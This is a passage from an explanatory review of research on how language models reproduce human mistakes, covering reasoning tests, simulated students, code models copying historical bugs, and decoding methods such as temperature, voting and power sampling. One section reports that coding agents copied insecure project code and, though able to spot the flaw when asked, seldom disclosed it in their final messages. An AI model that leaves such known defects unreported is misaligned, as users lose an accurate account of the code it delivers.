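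The evidence is fairly weak. A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the differences between models unexplained, and the researchers compared the models with a theory's predictions, not with people's answers to the same 383 problems. The measure of correctness is also unusual, because a conclusion that just repeats a premise is logically valid, so a cautious model could score well without reasoning much. That may help explain why stronger models had no advantage. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, which may do better.

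### When the right answer is unusual

A model can also get a question wrong because the right answer is something people rarely write, even if what they usually write is correct. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Embers of autoregression* with simple puzzles that have only one right answer. In one, GPT-4 had to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it got 97% right when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

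McCoy and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output, given the input, is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the output is as text. Only one message fits the code exactly, so the second factor should not matter. But if the model decodes imperfectly, several messages seem possible, and the model is more likely to produce the more common ones.

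In one test, GPT-4 wrote that people's names were "changed" for security reasons, when the correct message said "chanted". If the model's decoding favours "chanted" by 20 to 1, but "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence, the combined odds are 5 to 1 in favour of "changed".

Models also do better on familiar versions of a task. Shifting the alphabet by 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers online, while shifting it by 12 is no harder but rare. GPT-4 got at least half of the messages right for each of the three most common shifts and under 3% for every other shift. When models counted the words in a list, they were often most accurate when the answer was a multiple of ten, which people write more often than other numbers.

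These tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and asked them to answer without writing out any reasoning. McCoy and colleagues note that other ways of prompting can raise accuracy substantially, and they claim only that unusual answers are harder than common ones.

The misreading of "chanted" is the model's own error, but it leads to a very ordinary sentence. So a wrong answer can sound like something a person would write without being a mistake that people make. The same may be true of some of the exam results, since students and models can both choose a wrong option because its wording is familiar.

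### Simulated people who know too much

So far the models have mostly been giving their own answers. When researchers instead ask a model to answer as someone else would, it can have the opposite problem and make too few mistakes.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, had language models complete the records of imaginary experiments, with a different surname for each participant. One experiment asked for numerical facts, such as the number of bones in an adult's body. Real people's estimates vary a lot, and the middle estimate of a crowd is often close to the truth. With the most recent model in their main series, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including the melting point of aluminium, 660 degrees Celsius. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also gave unrealistically accurate answers.

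The researchers also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old thinks about a trip to the moon. The girl divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and correctly gets about 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

Aher and colleagues suspect that training models to be truthful caused the problem, because earlier models did not have it. They can't be sure, since the newer models also differed in other ways. The text the models were first trained on may also have contributed, because someone who writes down the melting point of aluminium has usually looked it up. Such text contains few uninformed guesses, so even a perfect predictor of it could overestimate what people know.

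The distortion did not affect every kind of behaviour. In a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, 75% of the 100 simulated participants followed orders to the end, compared with 65% of Milgram's 40 real ones. The models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's study, but to produce a similar result the models would also have needed a rough estimate of how often people obey.

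Later models also have trouble imitating people who know less. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models questions from medical, English and college admission exams, and told them to answer as a weak, average or strong student. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. When GPT-5 was told to answer as a weak student, its accuracy went from 92.4% to 91.4% on the mathematics questions and from 97.6% to 97.8% on the reading and writing questions.

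The models also had difficulty with different questions than the students did. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. The correlation between question difficulty for models and for students ranged from 0.13 to 0.39, depending on the exam.

A chess model set to a low rating does play worse, because it has trained on millions of moves labelled with the player's rating. Language models have much less labelled evidence of how a weak student would answer. Li and colleagues' prompts also barely described what a weak student can and can't do. The researchers acknowledge that giving the models examples of real students' mistakes, or training them further on students' answers, might work better.

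### Simulated classrooms

More detailed instructions seem to help. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 multiple-choice questions from the mathematics tests that the US government gives to a national sample of schoolchildren. They told ten open models to play students at one of four skill levels, using the test's own descriptions of what students at each level can do. For each question, they simulated a class of up to 300 students and compared the share of correct answers with the share among real students.

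These simulated students differed by skill level, and their results correlated with how hard real students found each question. For the individual models that the researchers highlight, the correlations were mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. An average of three Gemma models reached 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three school grades. The researchers picked those models for their good results on the same questions, so the figures are probably a little too high. Correlation also doesn't measure the overall error rate, so a simulated class that scored 20 points too high on every question would still have a correlation of 1.

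When models were asked directly what percentage of students would answer a question correctly, the correlations between their estimates and actual difficulty were close to zero, even for GPT-4o. The models' own answers to the questions therefore contained information about difficulty that was missing from their estimates.

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker mathematical skills make better simulated students. A Gemma model that could solve 74% of the questions itself had a correlation of 0.78 for the oldest students, while a Llama model that could solve 92% did relatively poorly. This is plausible because a model that can't reliably solve a question is more likely to get it wrong when simulating a student. If so, some of the match comes from the model's own limits rather than from knowledge of students. But ability can't be the whole explanation, because another Llama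 model and another Gemma model solved similar shares of the questions (81% and 83%), yet the Llama's correlations were about 0.43 and the Gemma's were above 0.7.

The match largely disappeared for the specific wrong answers students chose. The simulated students' most common wrong answer was the same as the real students' on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. The paper gives the chance level as 25% for questions with four options, but only three of the options are wrong, so a randomly chosen wrong answer would match 33% of the time. At least one model therefore did no better than guessing. A teacher could use a simulated class to find out which questions are hard, but not which misunderstandings to expect.

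### Predicting one person's mistakes

An even stricter test is to predict the mistake a particular person will make on a particular occasion. A 2026 research note, *Can we reproduce specific human error modes with LM user simulators?*, tried this with a memory task in which people see a short sequence of digits and type it back. An earlier project had made language models forget more like people by giving them a memory with only four slots. One of these models recalled 87% of the note's test sequences correctly, close to the 85% the earlier project reported for people.

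The note then compared the model's output with what individual people had typed. In 52 places, a person had typed a wrong digit or stopped too early. The model made the same mistake in 4 of those places, typing digits at random would have matched in 3, and a simple statistical program trained on other human answers matched in 7. With so few mistakes, these differences could easily be due to chance.

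Low scores are unsurprising here because even a perfect imitator can't predict when a random slip will happen. A fairer test would check whether a model's errors have the same pattern as people's over many trials, for example whether it loses digits from the middle of a sequence more often than from the ends.

Overall prediction scores can hide this problem. A program that always predicted the correct digit would match 90% of what people typed but predict none of their mistakes.

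The same issue arises with Centaur, an ambitious attempt to model human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) call it a "foundation model of human cognition" in *Centaur*. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of the project, says Centaur performs remarkably well on a benchmark that Centaur's creators designed to measure how well models predict human behaviour.

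Centaur learns from records of what people did rather than from a description of them, an approach Li and colleagues left untested in students. The records include bad choices as well as good ones, so training on them should reduce the tendency to be too accurate, at least in tasks like those in the data. According to the critique, anyone judging such a model needs to examine its training data carefully. A model trained on many similar experiments may predict the usual choice in each without making it for the same reasons as people.

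An average score is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts errors, because people's correct choices can dominate it. A more useful test would score Centaur separately on the trials where participants chose badly, and check whether its probability for each bad option matches how often people chose it.

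## Code models and the bugs in their training data

Programmers usually save every version of a program, so when someone fixes a bug, the project's history contains the faulty line, the corrected line and the surrounding code. The correction is good evidence of what the programmer who wrote the faulty line intended. Researchers can therefore test whether a model copies individual mistakes. They give it the code that came before the faulty line and check whether it continues with the bug, the fix or something else.

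Code models often write the same bug a programmer did, in some tests twice as often as they write the fix. But these tests use only places where a programmer is known to have made a mistake, and copying people is just one of several possible reasons for the result.

### Simple, stupid bugs

*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 16,899 bugs from popular Java projects. Fixing each bug required changing only one statement, for example by replacing a variable name. Two of the models were versions of Codex, the OpenAI model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and the other seven were open models. Each model received the code before the bug and wrote the next 64 tokens.

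The larger Codex reproduced the known bug in 26% of cases and the known fix in 13%. The nine models reproduced between 1.3 and 2.1 bugs for every fix.

In the other 60% of cases, Codex's code matched neither version. The researchers checked 401 of these completions by hand and judged 90% of them wrong, so Codex most often made an error of its own rather than repeating the programmer's. About 5% were equivalent to the fix and 3% to the bug, and counting them would lower Codex's ratio of bugs to fixes from about 2 to about 1.75.

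### Places where someone went wrong

The test includes only lines that had a bug, so the programmers' error rate in this sample is 100%. Bugs of this kind occur about once in 1,600 lines, so a ratio of two to one does not mean that two-thirds of a model's code is faulty. If the sample is typical, someone who accepted all of Codex's suggestions would repeat an old bug about once in 6,000 lines. The test doesn't measure how many new bugs Codex would add elsewhere.

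The researchers chose lines where a programmer had slipped, which also helps to explain the result. If programmers' slips were random and equally likely on every line, a perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 would go wrong on these lines about once in 1,600 attempts, as on any other line. Codex made the programmer's exact mistake more than 400 times as often as that, so it can't mostly have been copying random slips. Either it had memorized the files, or something about these places makes the mistake likely.

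### Bugs and fixes in equal numbers

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test on 546 defects from real Java projects, using seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4o. They looked only at the first line each model wrote. On average, a model produced 151 correct lines, 149 buggy lines and 246 that resembled neither version.

The researchers also tested the models on ordinary lines with a similar structure, mostly from the same files. GPT-4 wrote exactly the right line in 30% of these cases, compared with 12% at the sites of old bugs. This supports the idea that the bug sites are unusually difficult.

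The even split between correct and buggy lines is weaker evidence than it looks. When a line matched neither the fix nor the bug exactly, the researchers classified it by which one its text was closer to. The two often differ by only a few characters, so a line that was wrong in some other way could end up in either group almost by chance. Exact matches are safer to interpret, and they averaged 71 fixes and 59 bugs per model. By that measure, the models produced the fix slightly more often than the bug, whereas Codex had produced the bug more often. One possible reason is that the newer models' training data included the fixes, since the bugs come from Defects4J, a widely used research collection.

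Guo and colleagues write that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to historical bugs, but the counts in their results give about 40%. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was tested separately because such models are too slow for ordinary code completion. It wrote 192 correct lines and 178 buggy ones, a ratio hardly better than that of the other models. Its output exactly matched the fixed code in 76 cases and the buggy code in 65.

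### Memory or a tempting mistake

A model might repeat an old bug for at least three reasons. It may have memorized the faulty file. The faulty line may be what most people would write at that point, just as many people answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball puzzle. Or the code so far may look like the work of a careless programmer, whose next line is also likely to be faulty.

Codex seems unlikely to have memorized most of its bugs. Programmers had fixed all the bugs in Jesse and colleagues' sample by February 2019, and OpenAI collected Codex's training data in 2020 or later. A model that had memorized the current files would have written the fixes. Old copies may have survived in other projects, but it would be odd if they outweighed the corrected versions so heavily.

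For GPT-4o, memorization probably matters more. Guo and colleagues repeated their test on bugs from 2021 to 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-4o's rate of exact copies fell from 28% on the older bugs to 6% on the newer ones. Gemma's rose from 3% to 6%, so the newer bugs were not harder to guess in general. Guo and colleagues treat the newer results as confirming the older ones because the models still produced correct and buggy lines about equally often. But the drop in GPT-4o's exact copies suggests that it had memorized many of the older bugs.

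There is also some evidence that the bugs Codex repeats are easy to make. When Codex reproduced a bug, the project's programmers had saved a median of 265 changes before someone fixed it, compared with 106 when Codex wrote the fix instead. The repeated bugs were apparently harder for people to notice too, as one would expect of shared errors. Codex also gave its buggy lines about the same probability as its correct ones.

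Lowering the temperature can't reliably remove a mistake that is as likely as the right answer. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, about half of the lines classified as either correct or buggy were correct at almost every temperature from 0.1 to 1.6. Higher temperatures mainly produced more lines that resembled neither version. Choosing the line most similar to the other candidates gave 51% correct, letting a language model choose gave 49%, and using a separate model trained to recognize faulty lines gave 47.5%. The classification was rough, so a small improvement could have gone undetected, but not a large one.

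### Imitating a careless author

The chess models played worse when the earlier moves suggested a weak player. To test whether code models do something similar, researchers need prompts that contain flaws but not the bug they are looking for.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether Codex writes worse code after seeing buggy examples. They used 158 short programming problems and put three other solved problems before each one. The solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with errors such as counting one item too many. Codex wrote worse code after the faulty examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling the models to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

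*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, but their disadvantage after faulty examples grew with size. It attributes this growing disadvantage to better imitation, since buggy code in the training data tends to be followed by more buggy code.

Chen and colleagues doubted that confusion over unfamiliar input was a large factor in Codex's results, because public code contains plenty of bugs like the ones they used. Codex also wrote better code when given good examples than when given none, so its usual output was below its best. The researchers call this a form of misalignment, because the model could write better code and could probably learn to recognize when the user wanted it.

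Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report a much larger drop in quality, with a different cause, in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They gave models the first part of a solution, sometimes with one operator reversed, such as a plus changed to a minus. One version of CodeGen, an open model, passed the tests 54.9% of the time after a correct beginning and 3.1% after an altered one. It passed 9.3% of the time with no beginning.

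In 90% of the failed cases, the model's usual continuations were the same as before the change. The model had continued as if the operator were still correct. If it had switched to imitating a worse programmer, its continuations would have changed. Ignoring the alteration usually led to failure because the researchers had kept only alterations that made the original solution fail.

Models can also copy a mistake from the code in their prompt. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a programmer needs to combine two status flags, which requires the "bitwise or" operator. The programmer reuses code that adds the flags with a plus sign, which works for some values but not others. GPT-4o gave the plus sign a probability of 100% when the reused code contained it. When the researchers left the operator blank, GPT-4o chose the right one, and when they put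 in a minus sign, it corrected the mistake.

If GPT-4o had been imitating a careless author, the minus sign should have led to errors too. It seems to have copied the plus sign because it looked reasonable. This is only one example, but the researchers also tested four models on 3,683 bugs of this type, in which code that is correct elsewhere is wrong in its new setting. The best model fixed 52% of them, and the models often copied the bug into their answers.

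### Comments, warnings and repairs

Jesse and colleagues tried adding comments, the notes in ordinary language that programmers put in code to explain it. Another model wrote each comment from either the fixed or the buggy line. The table shows how the comments affected the larger version of Codex.

| Added to the preceding code | Known bug | Known fix | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 13% | 60% |
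| Comment based on the fixed line | 32% | 30% | 38% |
| Comment based on the buggy line | 36% | 23% | 41% |
| The bug and how to fix it | 39% | 36% | 25% |

Comments based on the buggy line and comments based on the fixed line both improved Codex's ratio of fixes to bugs, and the researchers conclude that comments help even when they are misleading. But Codex also wrote more of the known bugs in every case. The comments seem to have made both versions more likely by indicating what the line was about. Comments based on the fixed line also contained information about the right answer that a programmer about to make the mistake might not be able to supply. For the seven open models, comments based on the buggy line made the ratio worse.

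Faulty code can lead a coding assistant to write more defects even after a programmer has disabled the code by turning it into a comment. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed disabled faulty code near the point where Copilot or Cursor had to continue a program. The assistants produced more defects than when there was no disabled code or when the disabled code was random. This happened even when the researchers had cut off the second half of the faulty code, so the assistants were completing the pattern as well as copying it. Labelling the code as vulnerable made little difference, and telling the assistants to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 22%.

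Repairing the code is another option, but it can damage correct code. Dinh and colleagues used one model to find and rewrite the most suspicious line before CodeGen continued the program. This raised the pass rate from 3.1% to 24.9% when the beginning contained a bug, but lowered it from 54.9% to 49.6% when it did not. On these figures, the method improves the overall pass rate only if more than about one beginning in five has a bug. Repairing the finished program instead gave pass rates of 23.6% with a bug and 27.7% without one, so it helps overall only if more than half of the beginnings have a bug. These bugs were artificial, and the repairs helped much less with realistic bugs from programming contests.

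### Current coding agents

The models in these experiments are old, and most of them learned mainly by predicting text. Developers now also train coding models to write code that passes tests, which rewards working code whether or not a person would have written it. Current models also usually work as agents that can search a whole project, edit files and run programs.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models working as agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects at a place where a security flaw had once occurred, and told the agent to write the missing part. They varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was safe or unsafe, for example whether it checked that data fits into the available memory. They then ran the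 program on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

The share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average when code elsewhere in the project was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. The experiment used only 20 pairs of tasks, all chosen because the project contained similar code to copy, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday programming. In a second experiment, where the agents wrote new web applications next to existing ones that they did not need to consult, the gap was 8 points.

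The second experiment also gives some evidence that the agents were not imitating careless authors. Someone who makes one kind of security mistake is presumably more likely to make others, so an agent that had inferred carelessness should write less secure code in general. But the agents mostly reproduced the specific kind of flaw they had seen. When the neighbouring applications had only flaws that could not occur in the new one, the effect on its security was small and inconsistent. This differs from Codex's behaviour in 2021, but ordinary bugs and security flaws may not be comparable signs of carelessness.

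In the C and C++ projects, the gap between safe and unsafe surrounding code grew to between 39 and 55 points when Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's style. The gap was between 11 and 32 points when they warned the agents not to copy bugs or gave them a general reminder about security. In the web applications, the warning also reduced the benefit of safe surrounding code, which suggests that the agents relied less on existing code, whether safe or unsafe.

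The agents often knew enough to avoid the flaws. When the researchers asked three of them to review the insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw in 70% of cases. When asked instead to explain their choice, they said in 77% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. Such explanations are not always reliable, but these agree with the controlled comparison. Unless asked, agents rarely mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 raised it in 12% of its final messages about insecure code, Claude Opus 5 in 6%, and the other three never did.

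## Choosing one answer from many: temperature and voting in text

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, choosing the line of code most similar to the other candidates did little to filter out copied bugs. On school mathematics problems, a similar method has raised a model's accuracy from 57% to 74%. Like a low temperature, this is a way to find what the model is most likely to answer. But for anything longer than one token, "most likely" can refer to the next token, the whole text or the answer the text gives, and these can lead to different choices.

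### Tokens, texts and answers

Suppose someone asks a model whether sugar makes children hyperactive. The model begins with "No" 60% of the time and continues with "it doesn't" or "that's a myth" equally often. The other 40% of the time it begins with "Yes" and always continues with "it does". For simplicity, each continuation counts as one token.

Greedy decoding picks "No" and then one of its two continuations, producing a text with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The most probable text is "Yes, it does", at 0.4. But the most common answer is "No", at 0.6, split between two texts. Choosing the most probable text would therefore give the minority's answer, only because the minority always uses the same words.

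In other cases greedy decoding goes wrong. Suppose the question asks for a year, and the model writes "19" first 60% of the time, followed equally often by "12" or "13". The other 40% of the time it writes "2001". Since 1912 and 1913 each have a probability of only 30%, 2001 is both the most probable text and the most common answer. Greedy decoding still gives 1912 or 1913, because it picks "19" first.

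Counting answers finds the most common one in both cases. It requires many samples and a way to tell when two texts give the same answer, which is easy when the answer is a year but hard when it is an essay.

### When the most probable text is a bad one

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so finding the most probable one is usually impractical. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a search that does find it, for a model that translates English into German. Each added token lowers a text's probability, so the program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

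The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, the most probable translations scored 2.1. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, and beam search, which keeps the ten best partial translations at each step, scored 30.3. Neither method gave an empty translation. They worked well partly because they often missed the most probable translation. Beam search missed it for 58% of the sentences.

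Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, but Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfect model can have a bad most probable text. If a scientific paper could have 2^100 good abstracts, all equally likely, each would have a probability of about 8 × 10^−31. If some training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead, a bad text becomes the most probable one once the share of such examples passes 8 × 10^−30. One bad example in a trillion is far more than enough, yet at that rate a model that samples at temperature 1 would produce a bad text only once in a trillion attempts.

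A shared error in a short answer wins only if it is more common than the truth, but in a long text it can win even when it is extremely rare, if its wording is always the same and the good texts all differ. If a sentence has only 20 good translations, though, the ten bad texts would need to make up a third of the data to win.

The opposite happens with errors that vary. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a set of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. Samples from a perfect model would contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 would have none, but the most probable story would have no mistakes. (The paper gives the chance of a sample with no mistakes as 10^−100, which is actually the chance that every word is misspelled.)

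Their experiments fit this explanation. The most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a base model, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and most of the exceptions were requests for a fact with a single answer. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When the researchers fixed the length of a translation in advance, at up to 12 tokens, the most probable translation of that length was nearly always fluent and relevant. Model error probably matters too, since the most probable translation was empty half as often for a larger model in Stahlberg and Byrne's study.

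### Repetition

Greedy decoding can have similar problems, even though it doesn't always produce the most probable text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 continue web pages for up to 200 tokens using several decoding methods. The table shows how often the text ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. It also gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between at each step.

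| Text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.4 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.66% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.66% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.7 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.1 | 0.36% |

GPT-2 assigns much lower probability to human text than to greedy text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so they wouldn't write a text made only of the most expected words. The model also assigns a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, which makes loops hard to escape.

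Sampling at temperature 1 had the opposite fault. A perfect imitator's samples would have the same perplexity as human text, but GPT-2's were much less predictable and often incoherent. Thousands of unlikely tokens each got slightly too much probability, so together they were sampled often. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, removes this error by drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, here 95%.

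For news text, the main problem with greedy decoding seems to have been repetition. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, paid people to mark errors in paragraphs by GPT-3. Greedy decoding produced the most errors of all the settings tested, but with a penalty for words already used, it produced the fewest, about as few as in text written by humans.

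Newer models that reason before answering can also get stuck in loops. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher". With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the teacher. They explain that imperfect learning can cause this. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the right step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact, still at 30%, is now the most probable action, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly.

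A higher temperature let the student escape from loops, but its answers stayed longer than the teacher's because it hadn't learned the right step. Randomness can also replace an obvious fault with one that is harder to notice. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found that when models were asked for lists of facts, random sampling reduced repetition but increased the number of invented facts.

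### Questions with one right answer

A lower temperature usually helps when a question has one right answer, at least for base models. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that a low temperature raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 69.0% on competition mathematics, from 32.9% to 51.2% on short programming problems and from 27.8% to 35.3% on science questions.

Instruction-tuned models may benefit less from a low temperature. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models 240 arithmetic problems. The base model got 5.8% right with greedy decoding and 3.8% at temperature 1, while the two instruction-tuned models stayed near 12% and 30%. Instruction tuning may have already concentrated the models' probabilities, so that changing the temperature had little effect. But the base model's decline amounts to about five problems, and it was the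 only base model tested.

Temperature can also make little difference on problems that are too hard for a model. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 older problems from the AIME, a school mathematics competition. The model got 11.1% right with greedy decoding and 10.0% at a temperature of 0.6.

### Taking a vote

Greedy decoding follows one line of reasoning, so a single bad step can spoil the answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This method, called self-consistency, adds up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to the same answer, as with the two ways of saying "No" about sugar.

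On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain was smaller on questions that need less calculation. On a science test, for example, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 88.7%. UL2, a much weaker model, improved from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, so voting can help even a model that is usually wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the solution's whole text, but PaLM's accuracy was then only 59.9%. The probability of a text is the product of hundreds of factors, so one solution can easily outweigh all the others. When they adjusted the probabilities for length, the solutions had nearly equal weights and accuracy rose to 74.1%. Choosing the most common answer was therefore much more accurate than relying on the most probable text.

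With only two possible answers, the effect of voting is easy to calculate. If each of 11 independent samples is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(11, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed over k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k samples are right. For p = 60% this gives 75%, and for p = 40% it gives 25%. With 101 samples the figures are about 98% and 2%.

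Suppose a test has 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second. One sample per question gets 54 right on average, 11 votes get 60, and a very large number gets 70. But on the 30 harder questions, the number right falls from 12 to 7 and then to none. However many samples a model produces, a vote can't get more questions right than the number whose most common answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling.

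The best temperature for voting is often higher than for a single answer. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found that a small instruction-tuned model did best at low temperatures with few samples and at higher ones with many. They attribute this to variety, which gives the right answer more chances to appear, while the vote removes much of the extra noise. With many samples, they recommend temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task in question.

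### Why samples are not separate voters

The mathematics of voting comes from the study of juries, whose members each judge for themselves, but forty samples from one model all come from the same set of probabilities. The draws are independent, but any misconception in the model affects all of them. If the model nearly always gives 10 cents as the price of the ball, taking more samples after the first adds almost nothing.

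*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. An obvious remedy is to tell each attempt to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. The paper reports that this didn't work.

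Reasoning before answering makes wrong answers more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This harmed voting less than it might have, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the outcome. Althoubi also tested methods that give confident answers more weight, but none reliably beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and test.

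Even different models can share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Part of that gap may exist simply because weaker models can outvote the best one. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote missed an available correct answer on 14.1% of questions.

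### Sharpening whole texts

Temperature sharpens one token at a time. Karan and Du proposed sharpening the probabilities of whole texts instead, by raising each text's probability to a power α and rescaling. They call this power sampling, and mostly used α = 4. The two methods give the first token different weights:

- temperature 1/α: (Σ p(text))^α
- power sampling: Σ p(text)^α

Both sums run over all the texts that start with that token. Temperature adds up the texts' probabilities first, so it favours a token with many possible continuations, even if each is unlikely, while power sampling favours a token that leads to at least one very probable text.

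In the sugar example, a temperature of 0.25 raises the share of "No" from 60% to 84%. Power sampling with α = 4 lowers it to 39%, because "Yes, it does" is the most probable single text. In the example about years, the same change would help if 2001 were correct. Karan and Du argue that reasoning is typically like the second example. A tempting first step may lead to many different dead ends, while a good one leads to one clear solution.

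Since adding up every possible text is impractical, Karan and Du use a standard method called Metropolis–Hastings, which compares only two texts at a time. The program writes a draft, picks a random point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the new version or the old one at random, with odds that depend on their probabilities under the model. It does this ten times for every 192 tokens, so it generates about nine times as much text as usual.

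The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, programming | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, science | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
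| Phi-3.5-mini, mathematics | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, programming | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics for the Qwen model, without any training or any information about which answers were right. But a low temperature alone accounts for about three-quarters of its gain. Its largest advantage over reinforcement learning, with Phi-3.5-mini on programming, is partly due to reinforcement learning having made that model worse. The programming test has only 164 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance.

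Increasing α further did not help. Karan and Du note that the most probable text isn't necessarily the best reasoning, which matches the translation results.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) and *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced faster ways to do roughly what power sampling does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that power sampling had little benefit on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 13.8% and greedy decoding scored 13.3%, and on the 90 older problems it did slightly worse than greedy decoding. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. These are small tests of one model, but the failures are what we would expect from a method that favours highly probable texts.

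Power sampling can also make voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, took eight solutions per problem from each of three models and compared a plain vote with one weighted according to power sampling. The weighted vote did worse in seven of nine cases. In the worst case, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 34.1% with the plain vote to 15.7% with the weighted vote, below the 21.5% for a single sample.

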